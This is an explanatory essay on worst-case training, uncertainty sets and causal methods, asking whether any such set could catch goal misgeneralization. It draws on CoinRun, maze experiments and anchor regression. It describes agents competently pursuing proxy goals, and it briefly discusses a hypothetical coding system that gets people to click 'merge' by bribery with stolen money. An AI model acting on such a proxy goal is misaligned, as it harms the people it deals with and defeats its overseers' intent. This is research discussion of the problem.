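# Uncertainty sets as assumptions about deployment shift, and whether any set could cover advanced AI

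## Worst-case training and learned goals

Worst-case training fits a machine-learning model to perform acceptably across a whole collection of possible conditions, not only those that produced its training data. Statisticians and operations researchers call it distributionally robust optimization. The collection is called the uncertainty set, and someone has to choose it before training begins. That choice amounts to an assumption about how conditions in use will differ from those in training. If the assumption is wrong, a model that only makes predictions will make more errors than expected. A system that acts may also have learned to pursue something other than what its designers intended, with nothing in training to show the difference.

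### Average loss and worst-case loss

Suppose that situations $X$ turn up in training with probabilities $P$, the training distribution. A model with parameters $\theta$ incurs a loss $\ell(\theta; X)$ in each situation, a number that grows as the model does worse. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest expected loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P}\,[\ell(\theta; X)]$$

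Nobody knows $P$ exactly, so trainers minimize the average loss over a finite sample. This gives good reason to expect similar performance on new examples from $P$, but much less reason to expect it under a deployment shift, meaning any difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) gives the example of a translation system that learned mostly from news articles and then has to translate social media comments.

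Worst-case training replaces the single distribution $P$ with a set $U$ of distributions, and minimizes the highest expected loss that any member of the set produces:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sup_{Q \in U}\; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; X)]$$

"Sup" stands for supremum, which can usually be read as "maximum". The second formula is like a game in which the trainer picks the parameters and an opponent then picks, from $U$, the distribution on which those parameters do worst. If $U$ contains only $P$, the opponent must pick $P$, and the second formula reduces to the first.

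Call the chosen parameters $\theta^*$ and their worst-case value $V$. The guarantee is then

$$\text{if } Q \in U, \text{ then } \mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta^*; X)] \le V.$$

The proof takes one line, since a supremum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) point out in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that no other parameters would give a smaller bound. But the guarantee doesn't cover deployment distributions outside $U$, where the loss may be below $V$ or above it by any amount.

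Even for shifts inside the set, worst-case training guarantees only an upper bound on the loss, and that bound can be high. Duchi and Namkoong note that for a shift other than the worst one, the worst-case model need not do better than a model from ordinary training. In their experiments, it usually had somewhat worse average performance but lower losses on hard cases. Trainers also have to estimate the worst case from a sample, and Duchi and Namkoong prove that this estimate can converge more slowly as data accumulate when the set is wide enough to allow large shifts.

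Making $U$ enormous does not avoid the problem of choosing it. Michel's two conditions for a useful set are that it covers the distributions of interest and that it is not so pessimistic that no model does well on all of it. A very large set can violate the second condition. Suppose a task has two possible labels, and $U$ contains both the training distribution and a copy in which every label is reversed. A model that errs on a fraction $e$ of the first errs on $1-e$ of the second, so its worst-case error is at least one half, which is no better than random guessing.

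### From decision theory to machine learning

The worst-case rule is older than machine learning. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, finds forerunners in eighteenth-century work on measurement error, but the modern form comes from the mathematician Abraham Wald, who brought it into statistical decision theory in works of 1939, 1945 and 1950. Wald's rule, maximin, judges each option by its worst possible outcome and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. It attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. Sniedovich illustrates the rule with three options and five scenarios, where higher payoffs are better:

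| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Option C has the highest average payoff, 6.2, so someone who thought the scenarios equally likely would choose it. Maximin selects A, whose payoff is never below 4. That choice depends on which scenarios are in the table, and maximin protects only against those. Without scenario 3, the worst payoff of C rises to 5, so maximin selects C with an apparent guarantee of 5. If scenario 3 then happens, C yields 3.

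In 1973 Soyster started robust optimization by applying the same idea to mathematical optimization, where the scenarios became the possible values of uncertain quantities in a planning problem. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), the approach was then neglected until the late 1990s, when several groups revived and extended it. Its weakness is excessive caution, because it treats every value in the set alike and considers only the worst.

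The distributional version softens this by letting the opponent choose a probability distribution instead of a single outcome. Herbert Scarf had already done this in 1958 for a newsvendor who must decide how much stock to order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Much of the later work, including an influential 2010 paper by Delage and Ye, also used sets defined by a few such statistics. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so these sets always include some implausible ones. From 2013 onwards, researchers turned to sets of distributions within a chosen distance of the observed data. Kuhn and colleagues, who call the set of distributions an "ambiguity set", describe close ties between this work and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to mislead it.

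Duchi and Namkoong's sets are distance-based. The distributions in them can make a rare training situation common, but they cannot add a situation that had no chance of occurring in training. Duchi and Namkoong consider the general choice of distance measure and radius an important open question.

### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent takes actions in an environment, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The formulas above apply here too if $X$ is the environment the agent acts in, such as one level of a video game, and the loss is the negative of the reward.

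Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used such a game, CoinRun, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and their experiment became the standard example of a learned goal gone wrong. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels that varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents dodged the obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

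An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, which makes raw scores hard to interpret. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent picked up the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels and the comparison agent in 55.50%. The small gap may reflect only a difference in how well the agents stay alive.

Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that more randomization reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) report in *Goal Misgeneralization* that more varied training on CoinRun prevented the problem. A little variety helped less in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner and then widened the region in which it could appear. The agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

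The CoinRun agents could have learned to run to the wall or to run to the right, since both fit the results equally well. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right. But the part of the same network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The two components had the same training history but had learned to track different things, neither of which was the coin.

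### A wrong goal is not a loss of skill

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system that was rewarded for an intended goal in training competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. A proxy goal rewards nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. For example, if the coin is always at the right end of a game's training levels, moving right is a proxy for getting the coin. A distinguishing situation is one where pursuing the proxy scores worse on the intended goal than the best available behaviour, such as a level with the coin somewhere else.

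The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin agent to illustrate goal misgeneralization, which it distinguishes from goal misspecification, where developers or users give a system a flawed version of what they want. For Shah and colleagues, a system has a goal in a given setting if it performs the corresponding task well there, so the definition does not require anything like a desire inside the machine.

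Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for training to settle on a proxy. The training environment has to be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy has to correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They think both are easy to meet in real problems. When both hold, whether the agent learns the proxy depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution among those that fit the training data equally well.

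Inductive bias is hard to predict. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026) used the same learning algorithm, also with image-processing networks, but reported in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that agents usually favoured shape.

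Brown and Young's study is the much larger of the two. They trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession, and tested each on 276 pairings of objects where training had not determined which to prefer. The agents mostly did not wander aimlessly. A simple ranking of objects for each agent predicted which of two it would reach more often in about 90% of the pairings held back from the fitting. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. The mazes are toy environments, but these findings make it harder to dismiss the CoinRun result as a quirk of one game.

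An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows most clearly how pursuing the wrong goal differs from simply losing skill. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at first, and during training it could often follow an expert bot that did know. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated the terrain well but followed the bot and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them. It scored far below the 0 or 1 that standing still or moving at random would usually have earned.

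The worst-case formula represents both failures as high expected loss, but they differ in how high the loss can go. Langosco and colleagues argue that incompetence leads to accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. The distinction therefore matters more as systems improve, because greater skill makes incompetent failures rarer but makes an agent with the wrong goal better at pursuing it.

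There is also no general reason for the goal to improve along with the skill. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent that stays capable across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned how that environment works, including its causes and effects. But the theorem takes the agent's goal as given. Two goals can produce identical behaviour throughout training and different behaviour outside it, and the agent could use the same intact knowledge of the world to pursue either one.

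Greater capability can also create new situations in which the learned goal and the intended goal lead to different behavior. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming system that is trained on human approval of its code but learns to get people to click the "merge" button. This learned goal is harmless as long as writing useful code is the best way to get clicks, but not once the system can get them by other means, such as bribery with stolen money. Shah and colleagues call the details of this story quite implausible, and they concede that many of their real examples, which they designed to show the effect, reveal little about how often it occurs.

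By contrast, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that misgeneralization becomes narrower and less likely as systems become more capable and meet a wider range of environments, much as it does in humans. He observes that many known cases depend on very simple systems. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, for example, agents that needed keys to open chests hoarded keys. When Thorstad presented this strategy to the language model GPT-4o, it rejected the strategy as pointless and explained why.

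However, a model that can explain the right goal may still act on a different one. Goal misgeneralization concerns behavior, and Shah and colleagues' definition already assumes that the system could achieve the intended goal. They also found a mild case in a language model with 280 billion parameters. After ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns each, the model was given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, and it asked the user what 6 was. Thorstad's argument about severity is stronger. He grants that goals may misgeneralize to some degree but claims that no known example comes near the degree needed for a catastrophe, and all the experiments described here are compatible with that claim.

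### What the set would have to contain

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a variant of worst-case training based on regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return. In the dangerous kind of shift it describes, situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal make up a fraction $\alpha$ of training and a larger fraction $\beta$ of deployment. The risk of learning the proxy is greatest when $\alpha$ is close to zero, and the harm is greatest when $\beta$ is close to one.

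In the original CoinRun training, $\alpha$ was exactly zero. A set that only reweights training levels, like those of Duchi and Namkoong, would include no distribution with displaced coins at any radius, so worst-case training over it would not protect against the failure. If 2% of training levels had displaced coins, a large enough set of this kind could include distributions in which they are common.

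Langosco and colleagues knew which feature to vary because they had built the test around it. Designers of other systems seldom know this. Every training process holds many features of the world fixed, and Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a pandemic or a major war and the low price of clean water. Any of these might be the reason a proxy goal and the intended goal produce the same behavior. Shah and colleagues see anticipating all the relevant variety before deployment as a core difficulty. Worst-case training does not help with this, because it starts from a set that someone has already chosen. It remains unclear which set would contain the situations that reveal a wrong goal, and on what grounds to choose it.

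## Choosing the set from shifts already known

Ordinary training assumes that deployment will not differ from training at all. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* that most work on predictive models makes this assumption by default. The case for worst-case training starts from the fact that every method assumes something about deployment. A trainer who has to choose a set must at least write the assumption down, so other people can object to it, compare it with shifts that have happened, and improve it. Kuhn and colleagues accordingly define the set as the distributions consistent with whatever structural or statistical information is available.

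Duan and colleagues describe a case where the unwritten assumption failed. A large American online retailer had a model to predict which new customers would stop buying within a year, trained on people who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the company ran its first "buy one, get two free" promotion, having never offered more than 20% off. It then used the model on customers who joined a year or more after that. A neural network's score fell from 0.729 to 0.676, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

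Different kinds of customers were arriving, which is an X-shift, a change in which inputs occur. There was also a Y|X-shift, a change in the outcome that goes with a given input. Customers who got large discounts by email had been more likely to leave, and now they were more likely to stay. A set that let only the mix of customers vary would have covered the X-shift but not the Y|X-shift. Duan and colleagues advise researchers to list possible shifts early, simulate them, and report worst-case results beside the averages. This is sensible advice, but it would have helped here only if someone had thought of a promotion like this one.

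### Sets as claims about deployment

CoinRun lets us compare the common kinds of set numerically. Suppose an agent that was meant to collect coins has learned to run to the end wall, so it gets the coin only when the coin is there. (Real agents sometimes bump into a coin placed elsewhere, which this example ignores.) Let the loss be 1 for a missed coin and 0 for a collected one, so the expected loss is the failure rate. Let $a$ be the fraction of training levels in which the coin is away from the wall.

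Some sets limit the density ratio, the factor by which a situation may become more common. Choosing such a set means assuming that deployment will bring the same situations as training in different proportions. If the limit is $r$ and a fraction $a$ of training levels have a displaced coin, at most a fraction $ra$ of deployment levels can have one, so the worst failure rate is $\min(1, ra)$. With $a = 1\%$ and $r = 10$, it is 10%. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, show that such a bound is equivalent to scoring the model on its worst subsample of a fixed size. In this example, the subsample is the worst tenth of the training levels, and one in ten of those has a displaced coin. If $a = 0$, the worst failure rate is zero for any $r$. Similarly, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that data from an emergency department cannot reliably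 show how a model will do in intensive care, because some events happen only in intensive care.

Using a transport ball, usually called a Wasserstein ball, means assuming that deployment situations will be slightly altered versions of training situations. The trainer assigns a size to each alteration, and the ball of radius $p$ contains every distribution reachable by alterations with an average size of at most $p$. Let the size be the distance the coin moves, and let $c$ be the smallest movement that makes the agent miss it, the same in every level. With $a = 0$, the opponent can move the coin that far in a fraction $p/c$ of levels, so the worst failure rate is $\min(1, p/c)$. If $c$ is four tiles and $p$ is one tile, the rate is 25%. For other values of $a$, the opponent doesn't need to move the coin in levels where it is already displaced, so the rate is $\min(1, a + p/c)$.

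Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, use the same accounting for models trained on data such as survey answers. Their opponent leaves alone any record that the model already gets wrong. It ranks the others by the minimum cost of causing an error, then changes them in order, starting with the lowest, until the budget runs out. The costs matter as much as the budget. If the cost in CoinRun were the number of pixels changed in a picture of the whole level, moving the coin one tile would cost about as much as moving it twenty.

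Sets based on named groups allow the mix of groups to change but keep the distribution within each group fixed. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) leaves the grouping to the user, who might sort data by label, subcategory, or time and place of collection. If any mix is possible, the worst-case failure rate is the rate in the worst group. If the trainer sorts levels by whether the coin is at the wall, a single displaced coin in training is enough to make the worst rate 100%. But if the trainer sorts levels by background scenery, and displaced coins are equally common in front of every background, the worst rate is $a$.

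Using a parametric set means assuming that one identified process will change by a limited amount. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) consider a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result if so. The order is a clue to disease, and testing policies can change. They therefore add one adjustable number to the log-odds of testing a sick patient and another to the log-odds of testing a healthy one. They then search within a bound for the values at which the model performs worst, keeping the distribution of age and disease fixed.

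The equivalent in CoinRun is to add a number $\delta$ to the log-odds that the level generator displaces the coin. The new fraction of displaced coins is

$$a' = \frac{a\,e^{\delta}}{1 - a + a\,e^{\delta}}.$$

With $a = 1\%$ and odds that can grow at most tenfold, the worst failure rate is 9.2%. Thams and colleagues prove that their shifted distributions contain exactly the situations that were possible in training, so the worst failure rate is again zero when $a = 0$. A different parametric set could include a parameter for the coin's position, but someone would have to think to add it.

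The set of all distributions over levels makes no claim about deployment at all, and the agent's worst failure rate over it is 100%.

| Set | What may change | Worst failure rate, $a = 1\%$ | Worst failure rate, $a = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | How often known levels occur | 10% | 0% |
| Transport ball, $p = 1$ tile, $c = 4$ tiles | Where the coin lies, by one tile on average | 26% | 25% |
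| Groups: coin at the wall, coin elsewhere | The mix of the two groups | 100% | 0% (second group empty) |
| Parametric: odds of displacement up to 10 times higher | One setting of the level generator | 9.2% | 0% |
| All distributions | Everything | 100% | 100% |

### Whether the set changes what training prefers

These figures describe one fixed agent, but training has to choose between agents. When $a = 0$, the kind of set matters far more than its size for choosing between the wall-runner and an agent that always gets the coin. Both have a worst failure rate of zero over the density-ratio, group and parametric sets, so inductive bias determines which one training produces. Any transport ball with a positive radius separates them, because the wall-runner's worst failure rate over the ball is above zero.

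When $a = 1\%$, ordinary training already favours the coin-seeker by one percentage point. A density-ratio limit of 10 widens the gap to ten points but leaves the order unchanged. Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this for classifiers whose loss counts only right and wrong answers, with sets bounded by an f-divergence, one of a family of distances built from density ratios. Of two classifiers, the one with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, unless the worst case has reached 100%. The opponent can reweight every example separately, so it puts more weight on the errors, and the worst-case error depends only on how common they are.

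Hu and colleagues regard such sets as too flexible. Naming groups restricts the opponent to raising or lowering the weight of a whole group at once. In a letter-recognition task, their group-based method cut the error under the worst change in the mix of classes from 36.6% to 22.5%, though ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. Reweighting without groups cut the worst-case error only to 34.7%. But the test allowed the same kind of shift the method trained against, so we can't infer from it how the method would do under other shifts.

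A set can be useful without containing the deployment distribution. Shah and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and it learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. This modest variety was enough to make running to the wall a poor strategy. However, nothing guarantees such generalization, and the result may not carry over to other tasks, since a little variety helped less in the maze game of Langosco and colleagues.

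### Choosing the radius

A radius can protect against sampling error, which comes from having limited data, and against a real difference between the source of the data and deployment. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, note that sampling error fades as data accumulate, while the real difference typically does not. Much of the theory concerns sampling error. According to Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, most existing guarantees require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. Under that requirement, worst-case training is a remedy for overfitting and gives little help to someone who expects a large shift.

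Some methods estimate the radius from variation in the data already collected. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), which allows for changes within groups as well as in their proportions, describes many current choices as "heuristic or even arbitrary". Its procedure orders the examples in each group by similarity, holds out the top fifth and the bottom fifth in turn, and picks the radius that gives the best accuracy on minority groups in the held-out slices. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius near a high quantile of past forecasting errors, so that most of those errors would have fallen inside the set. Separate terms in its training objective keep the radius from inflating or collapsing.

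Justin and colleagues rely on domain knowledge instead. For each entry in the data, the user states a probability $\rho$ that it will stay as recorded. Each unit of change to that entry then counts as $\log\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ toward a limit on the opponent's total changes. Changing an answer that the user trusts at 90% counts as 2.3, and changing one trusted at 60% counts as 0.9, so the opponent changes doubtful answers first. The user still has to choose the limit, for example by cross-validation. When the experimenters knew the shift, the resulting trees gained up to 12.48% in worst-case accuracy and up to 4.85% in average accuracy over ordinary trees. The gains were similar when the stated probabilities were somewhat wrong.

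Methods that learn the radius from past data can measure variation only in features that varied in that data, but a proxy goal usually survives training because some feature did not vary. In the coin example, if every training level has its coin at the wall, so does every held-out slice, however extreme. The wall-runner succeeds on all of them, so the results give no reason to set the radius above zero.

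### Why not simply make it large?

*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) includes a small purchasing problem that shows the cost of excess width. The buyer orders an amount $z$ between 0 and 1 before learning the demand $y$, also between 0 and 1, and loses

$$z + 20\max(0,\, y - z).$$

The paper selects the radius by checking how often held-out batches of data satisfied the promised bound. At a radius of 1, the set contains every distribution of demand on the interval, so the only fully protective decision is to order the maximum, which always costs 1. If demand were always 0.2, ordering 0.2 would cost a fifth as much. The guarantee always holds at this radius, but the buyer's data no longer affect the decision.

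Chan and colleagues describe a more extreme version, in which the opponent may move a small fraction $\alpha$ of probability anywhere and the loss has no upper limit. The opponent can place that fraction on an arbitrarily bad outcome, so the worst-case loss is infinite for every decision, no matter how small $\alpha$ is. They attribute the problem to assuming no structure in the distribution. If the trainer can justify restricting the distribution to a particular family, that rules out many of the absurd cases.

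An unrealistic worst case is easy to recognize when the set has a plain interpretation. In the hospital example, Thams and colleagues find that the worst case without a bound has doctors testing every healthy patient and no sick ones. In a simple version of the example, the worst 20% subsample leads to the same policy. A clinician can see that no hospital works like that and can ask for a tighter set. This is the best evidence that writing an assumption down helps people correct it. Omissions are harder to catch, because a worst case computed inside the set doesn't show the clinician what lies outside it.

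An uncertainty set that is too wide also makes agents harder to compare. Over all CoinRun levels, the wall-runner has a worst-case failure rate of 100%, and so does a good coin-seeker that falls into a pit in even one level.

### When the direction is known but the size is not

Sometimes a trainer knows what will change but not by how much. A shop may expect demand to rise without knowing how far. Li and colleagues compare worst-case training in this position with robust satisficing, a method that needs no radius. The user instead names an acceptable expected loss $\tau$, and the method looks for the decision with the smallest $k$ such that

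$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \tau + k\,d(Q, P) \quad \text{for every distribution } Q,$$

where $d(Q, P)$ is the transport distance from the training distribution. Loss may rise above $\tau$ as deployment moves away from training, but it should rise as slowly as possible.

Let $D$ be the true distance between training and deployment, and $L$ the fastest rate at which the loss can change with distance. Li and colleagues derive upper bounds on how far each method falls short of the best decision for deployment. The parts that matter for the comparison are:

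$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary training:} &\quad L D \\
\text{worst-case training:} &\quad L \max(0,\, D - r) + \text{penalty}(r) \\
\text{robust satisficing:} &\quad k D + \epsilon
\end{aligned}$$

The penalty grows with the radius. The extra loss on the training data that the user agreed to accept is $\epsilon$. Worst-case training removes the part of the shift that the set covers. Robust satisficing reduces the harm per unit of shift, since $k$ is never larger than $L$.

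If the trainer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, setting $r = D$ makes the first term for worst-case training vanish, while $kD$ remains. The penalties are about equal, so the comparison favours worst-case training. If the trainer knows the direction but has to guess the size, robust satisficing has the better bound when the guess is at most a fraction $1 - k/L$ of the true size. If $k$ is half of $L$, that means a guess of half the true size or less. If the guess is correct or too large, the set covers the shift but the penalty for worst-case training is larger, and the theory does not establish which method is better.

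These comparisons use upper bounds, which can rank methods differently from their actual results. In one of the paper's examples, worst-case training with a radius below 1 picks the same decision as ordinary training, although their bounds differ. The simulations are therefore important. In one, a retailer stocked two products, and running out of the second cost more. When demand rose mainly for the second product and the retailer badly underestimated the rise, worst-case training and robust satisficing could both beat ordinary training, and robust satisficing could do best. When the retailer overestimated the rise, worst-case training did better than robust satisficing. When demand rose mainly for the first product, both methods guarded against shortages of the wrong product, and large overestimates made them do worse than ordinary training.

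In another simulation, ten shops had to order stock before demand rose, and could place emergency orders later at 30 per unit. Robust satisficing cost less than worst-case training when the guess was far too low. When the guess was too high, the result depended on the price of early stock. At 5 per unit, worst-case training led the shops to order so much that it cost far more than either alternative, but at 20 it could cost less than robust satisficing. So no method is always best for a trainer who knows only the direction of a shift, and the trainer has to consider whether the guess is likely to be too low or too high.

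Robust satisficing doesn't require a radius, but it still needs a measure of distance, and in the coin example the result depends on which measure is used. Suppose $a = 0$ and $\tau = 0$. If distance is how far the coin moves, the wall-runner has $k = 1/c$ and the coin-seeker has $k = 0$, so the method picks the coin-seeker. If distance depends on density ratios, levels with displaced coins are infinitely far away and both agents have $k = 0$.

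Li and colleagues acknowledge that decision makers may lack even partial information about a shift, and that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible. In CoinRun, knowing the direction of the shift would mean knowing that the coin's position would vary, and a designer who knew that could have varied it in training.

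## Using causal structure to go beyond observed shifts

The sets in the previous section limit how far deployment can move from training. Causal knowledge can sometimes remove that limit. If a trainer knows that some mechanism will stay the same, such as the way a drug lowers blood pressure, a model that relies on that mechanism can keep working under shifts much larger than any in its data. This approach treats a shift as an intervention, in which something outside the system changes a variable and the change spreads through mechanisms that otherwise work as before. The trainer no longer has to guess how large the shift will be, but must correctly identify which variables it can affect.

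### Protection in directions that varied in training

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, turn this idea into a method for linear prediction. The training data have to come from varied conditions, such as several laboratories or years, and a variable called the anchor records the condition for each example. Nothing else in the system may influence the anchor. The method splits the prediction error into a part that varies with the anchor and a remainder, and gives the first part extra weight $\gamma$:

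$$\min_b\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{remainder})^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{part that varies with the anchor})^2\big]$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary regression. For linear systems, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the weighted sum equals the highest expected squared error over an uncertainty set. The set contains shifts that push the variables in the same directions as the anchor did in training, with a squared size of up to $\gamma$ times the training value. So anchor regression is a form of worst-case training in which the trainer chooses the size of the shifts but takes their directions from the data.

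One of their examples has an input $X$, an outcome $Y$ and a hidden variable $H$ that affects both. These could be the activity levels of three genes, one of them unobserved. The anchor $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, depending on the experimental batch:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

$H$ and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to predict $Y$ as $bX$. Raising $X$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one unit, so the causal coefficient is 1. Ordinary regression picks $b \approx 1.67$, because a high $X$ in training is also a sign of a high $H$. That sign becomes misleading when something else pushes $X$ up. If deployment replaces $A$ with a shift $t$, the expected squared error is

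$$(1-b)^2(t^2+1) + (3-b)^2 + 1.$$

| Predictor | $b$ | $t = 0$ | $t = \pm 1$ (as in training) | $t = \sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ | $t = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 47.67 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 12.18 |
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal coefficient, $b = 1$, is the only one that removes $t$ from the formula, so it minimizes the worst-case error when shifts in $X$ can be arbitrarily large. For small shifts, it is the least accurate of the three. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ minimizes the worst-case error over shifts of up to 2.24, and the causal coefficient becomes more accurate than it at about 3.5. As $\gamma$ increases without limit, anchor regression approaches the causal coefficient here, and its guarantee extends to shifts of any size.

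The directions stay the same whatever the value of $\gamma$. In this example, the batches moved $X$ but not $H$. If $H$ rises by 2 and nothing else pushes $X$, the causal coefficient has an error of 21, against 10.33 for ordinary regression. Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that direct causal effects can predict badly under such shifts, however accurate the estimates are. If the anchor had also moved $H$ in training, anchor regression could have allowed for this shift.

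Shifts in hidden causes may be common. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses them to explain why ordinary training often rivals methods designed to find relationships that hold in every environment. When a hidden cause affects both the inputs and the outcome, a change in it can produce an X-shift and a Y|X-shift together, so the relationships that these methods assume to be constant may change. In one of the paper's simulations, $Y$ rose with $X$ inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope. Several methods built for shifted data also got the direction wrong. Adding a variable that carried information about the hidden cause improved the predictions, even though it might have been left out on purely causal grounds.

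### Directions that never varied

Anchor regression offers no guarantee for a direction in which the training environments did not differ. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, calculate the best that any method could do there. They assume that in each environment $e$

$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = \beta^{\top} X_e + \xi.$$

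Here $X_e$ is a list of inputs, $A_e$ is the shift that environment $e$ applies to them, and $\beta$ holds the true coefficients. The noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ can be correlated, because hidden causes may affect both the inputs and the outcome. The coefficients and the noise distribution are the same in every environment, and only $A_e$ changes. One training environment has no shift and serves as a reference.

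We can learn about $\beta$ by comparing how inputs and outcome vary together in a shifted environment and in the reference. The noise contributes equally to both, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the effect of the shift. This determines the part of $\beta$ in the seen directions, those in which some environment moved the inputs, but gives no information about the part in the unseen directions, which are at right angles to them.

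Many models fit the training data equally well in an unseen direction. Suppose an input never shifted in training and ordinary regression gives it a weight of 1. The input might raise the outcome by one unit, with no hidden cause, or it might lower the outcome by four units, with a hidden cause that raises both strongly enough to conceal this. Both models imply the same means, variances and correlations in every training environment, so more data from those environments would not help choose between them.

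CoinRun has a similar ambiguity between the coin and the wall, and the coin's position is an unseen direction. Shah and colleagues succeeded with modest variation in that position. This is consistent with anchor regression, in which a little variation in a direction is enough to protect against much larger shifts in it. But the anchor regression theorems are about linear predictors, so they do not guarantee this for a game-playing agent.

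### The cost of an unseen shift

Kostin and colleagues add a second opponent to worst-case training, who picks the worst model among those that fit the training data. They call the result the worst-case robust risk. For a predictor with weights $b$, it is

$$R_0(b) \;+\; h\,(\beta_S - b)^{\top} M\,(\beta_S - b) \;+\; g\,\big(K + \lVert b_U \rVert\big)^2, \qquad K = \sqrt{C^2 - \lVert \beta_S \rVert^2}.$$

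The first term is the expected squared error without any shift. The second is the error added by shifts in seen directions, where $\beta_S$ is the identified part of the coefficients, $M$ describes the pattern of the shifts and $h$ their strength. The third is the error added by shifts in unseen directions, where $b_U$ is the weight the predictor puts on those directions. $C$ is an assumed upper bound on the norm (length) of the true coefficients, and $K$ is the greatest norm their unidentified part can have.

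Suppose $C = 5$ and the identified part has norm 3. Then $K = \sqrt{25 - 9} = 4$. If there is a single unseen input, its true coefficient $\beta_U$ could be anything from $-4$ to $4$. Suppose deployment shifts this input by a random amount $u$ with mean square $g$. The shift changes the outcome by $\beta_U u$ and the prediction by $b_U u$, so the expected squared error rises by $g(\beta_U - b_U)^2$. In the worst case, $\beta_U$ has size 4 and the opposite sign to $b_U$, and the increase is $g(4 + |b_U|)^2$. This worst-case increase is $16g$ for a predictor that ignores the input and $25g$ for one that gives it a weight of 1.

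The size $g$ is a mean square, so doubling how far the input moves makes $g$ four times as large. The risk grows in proportion to $g$ even for the best predictor, because the outcome moves in a direction nobody can know. Ignoring the input avoids the additional error of predicting a move in the wrong direction.

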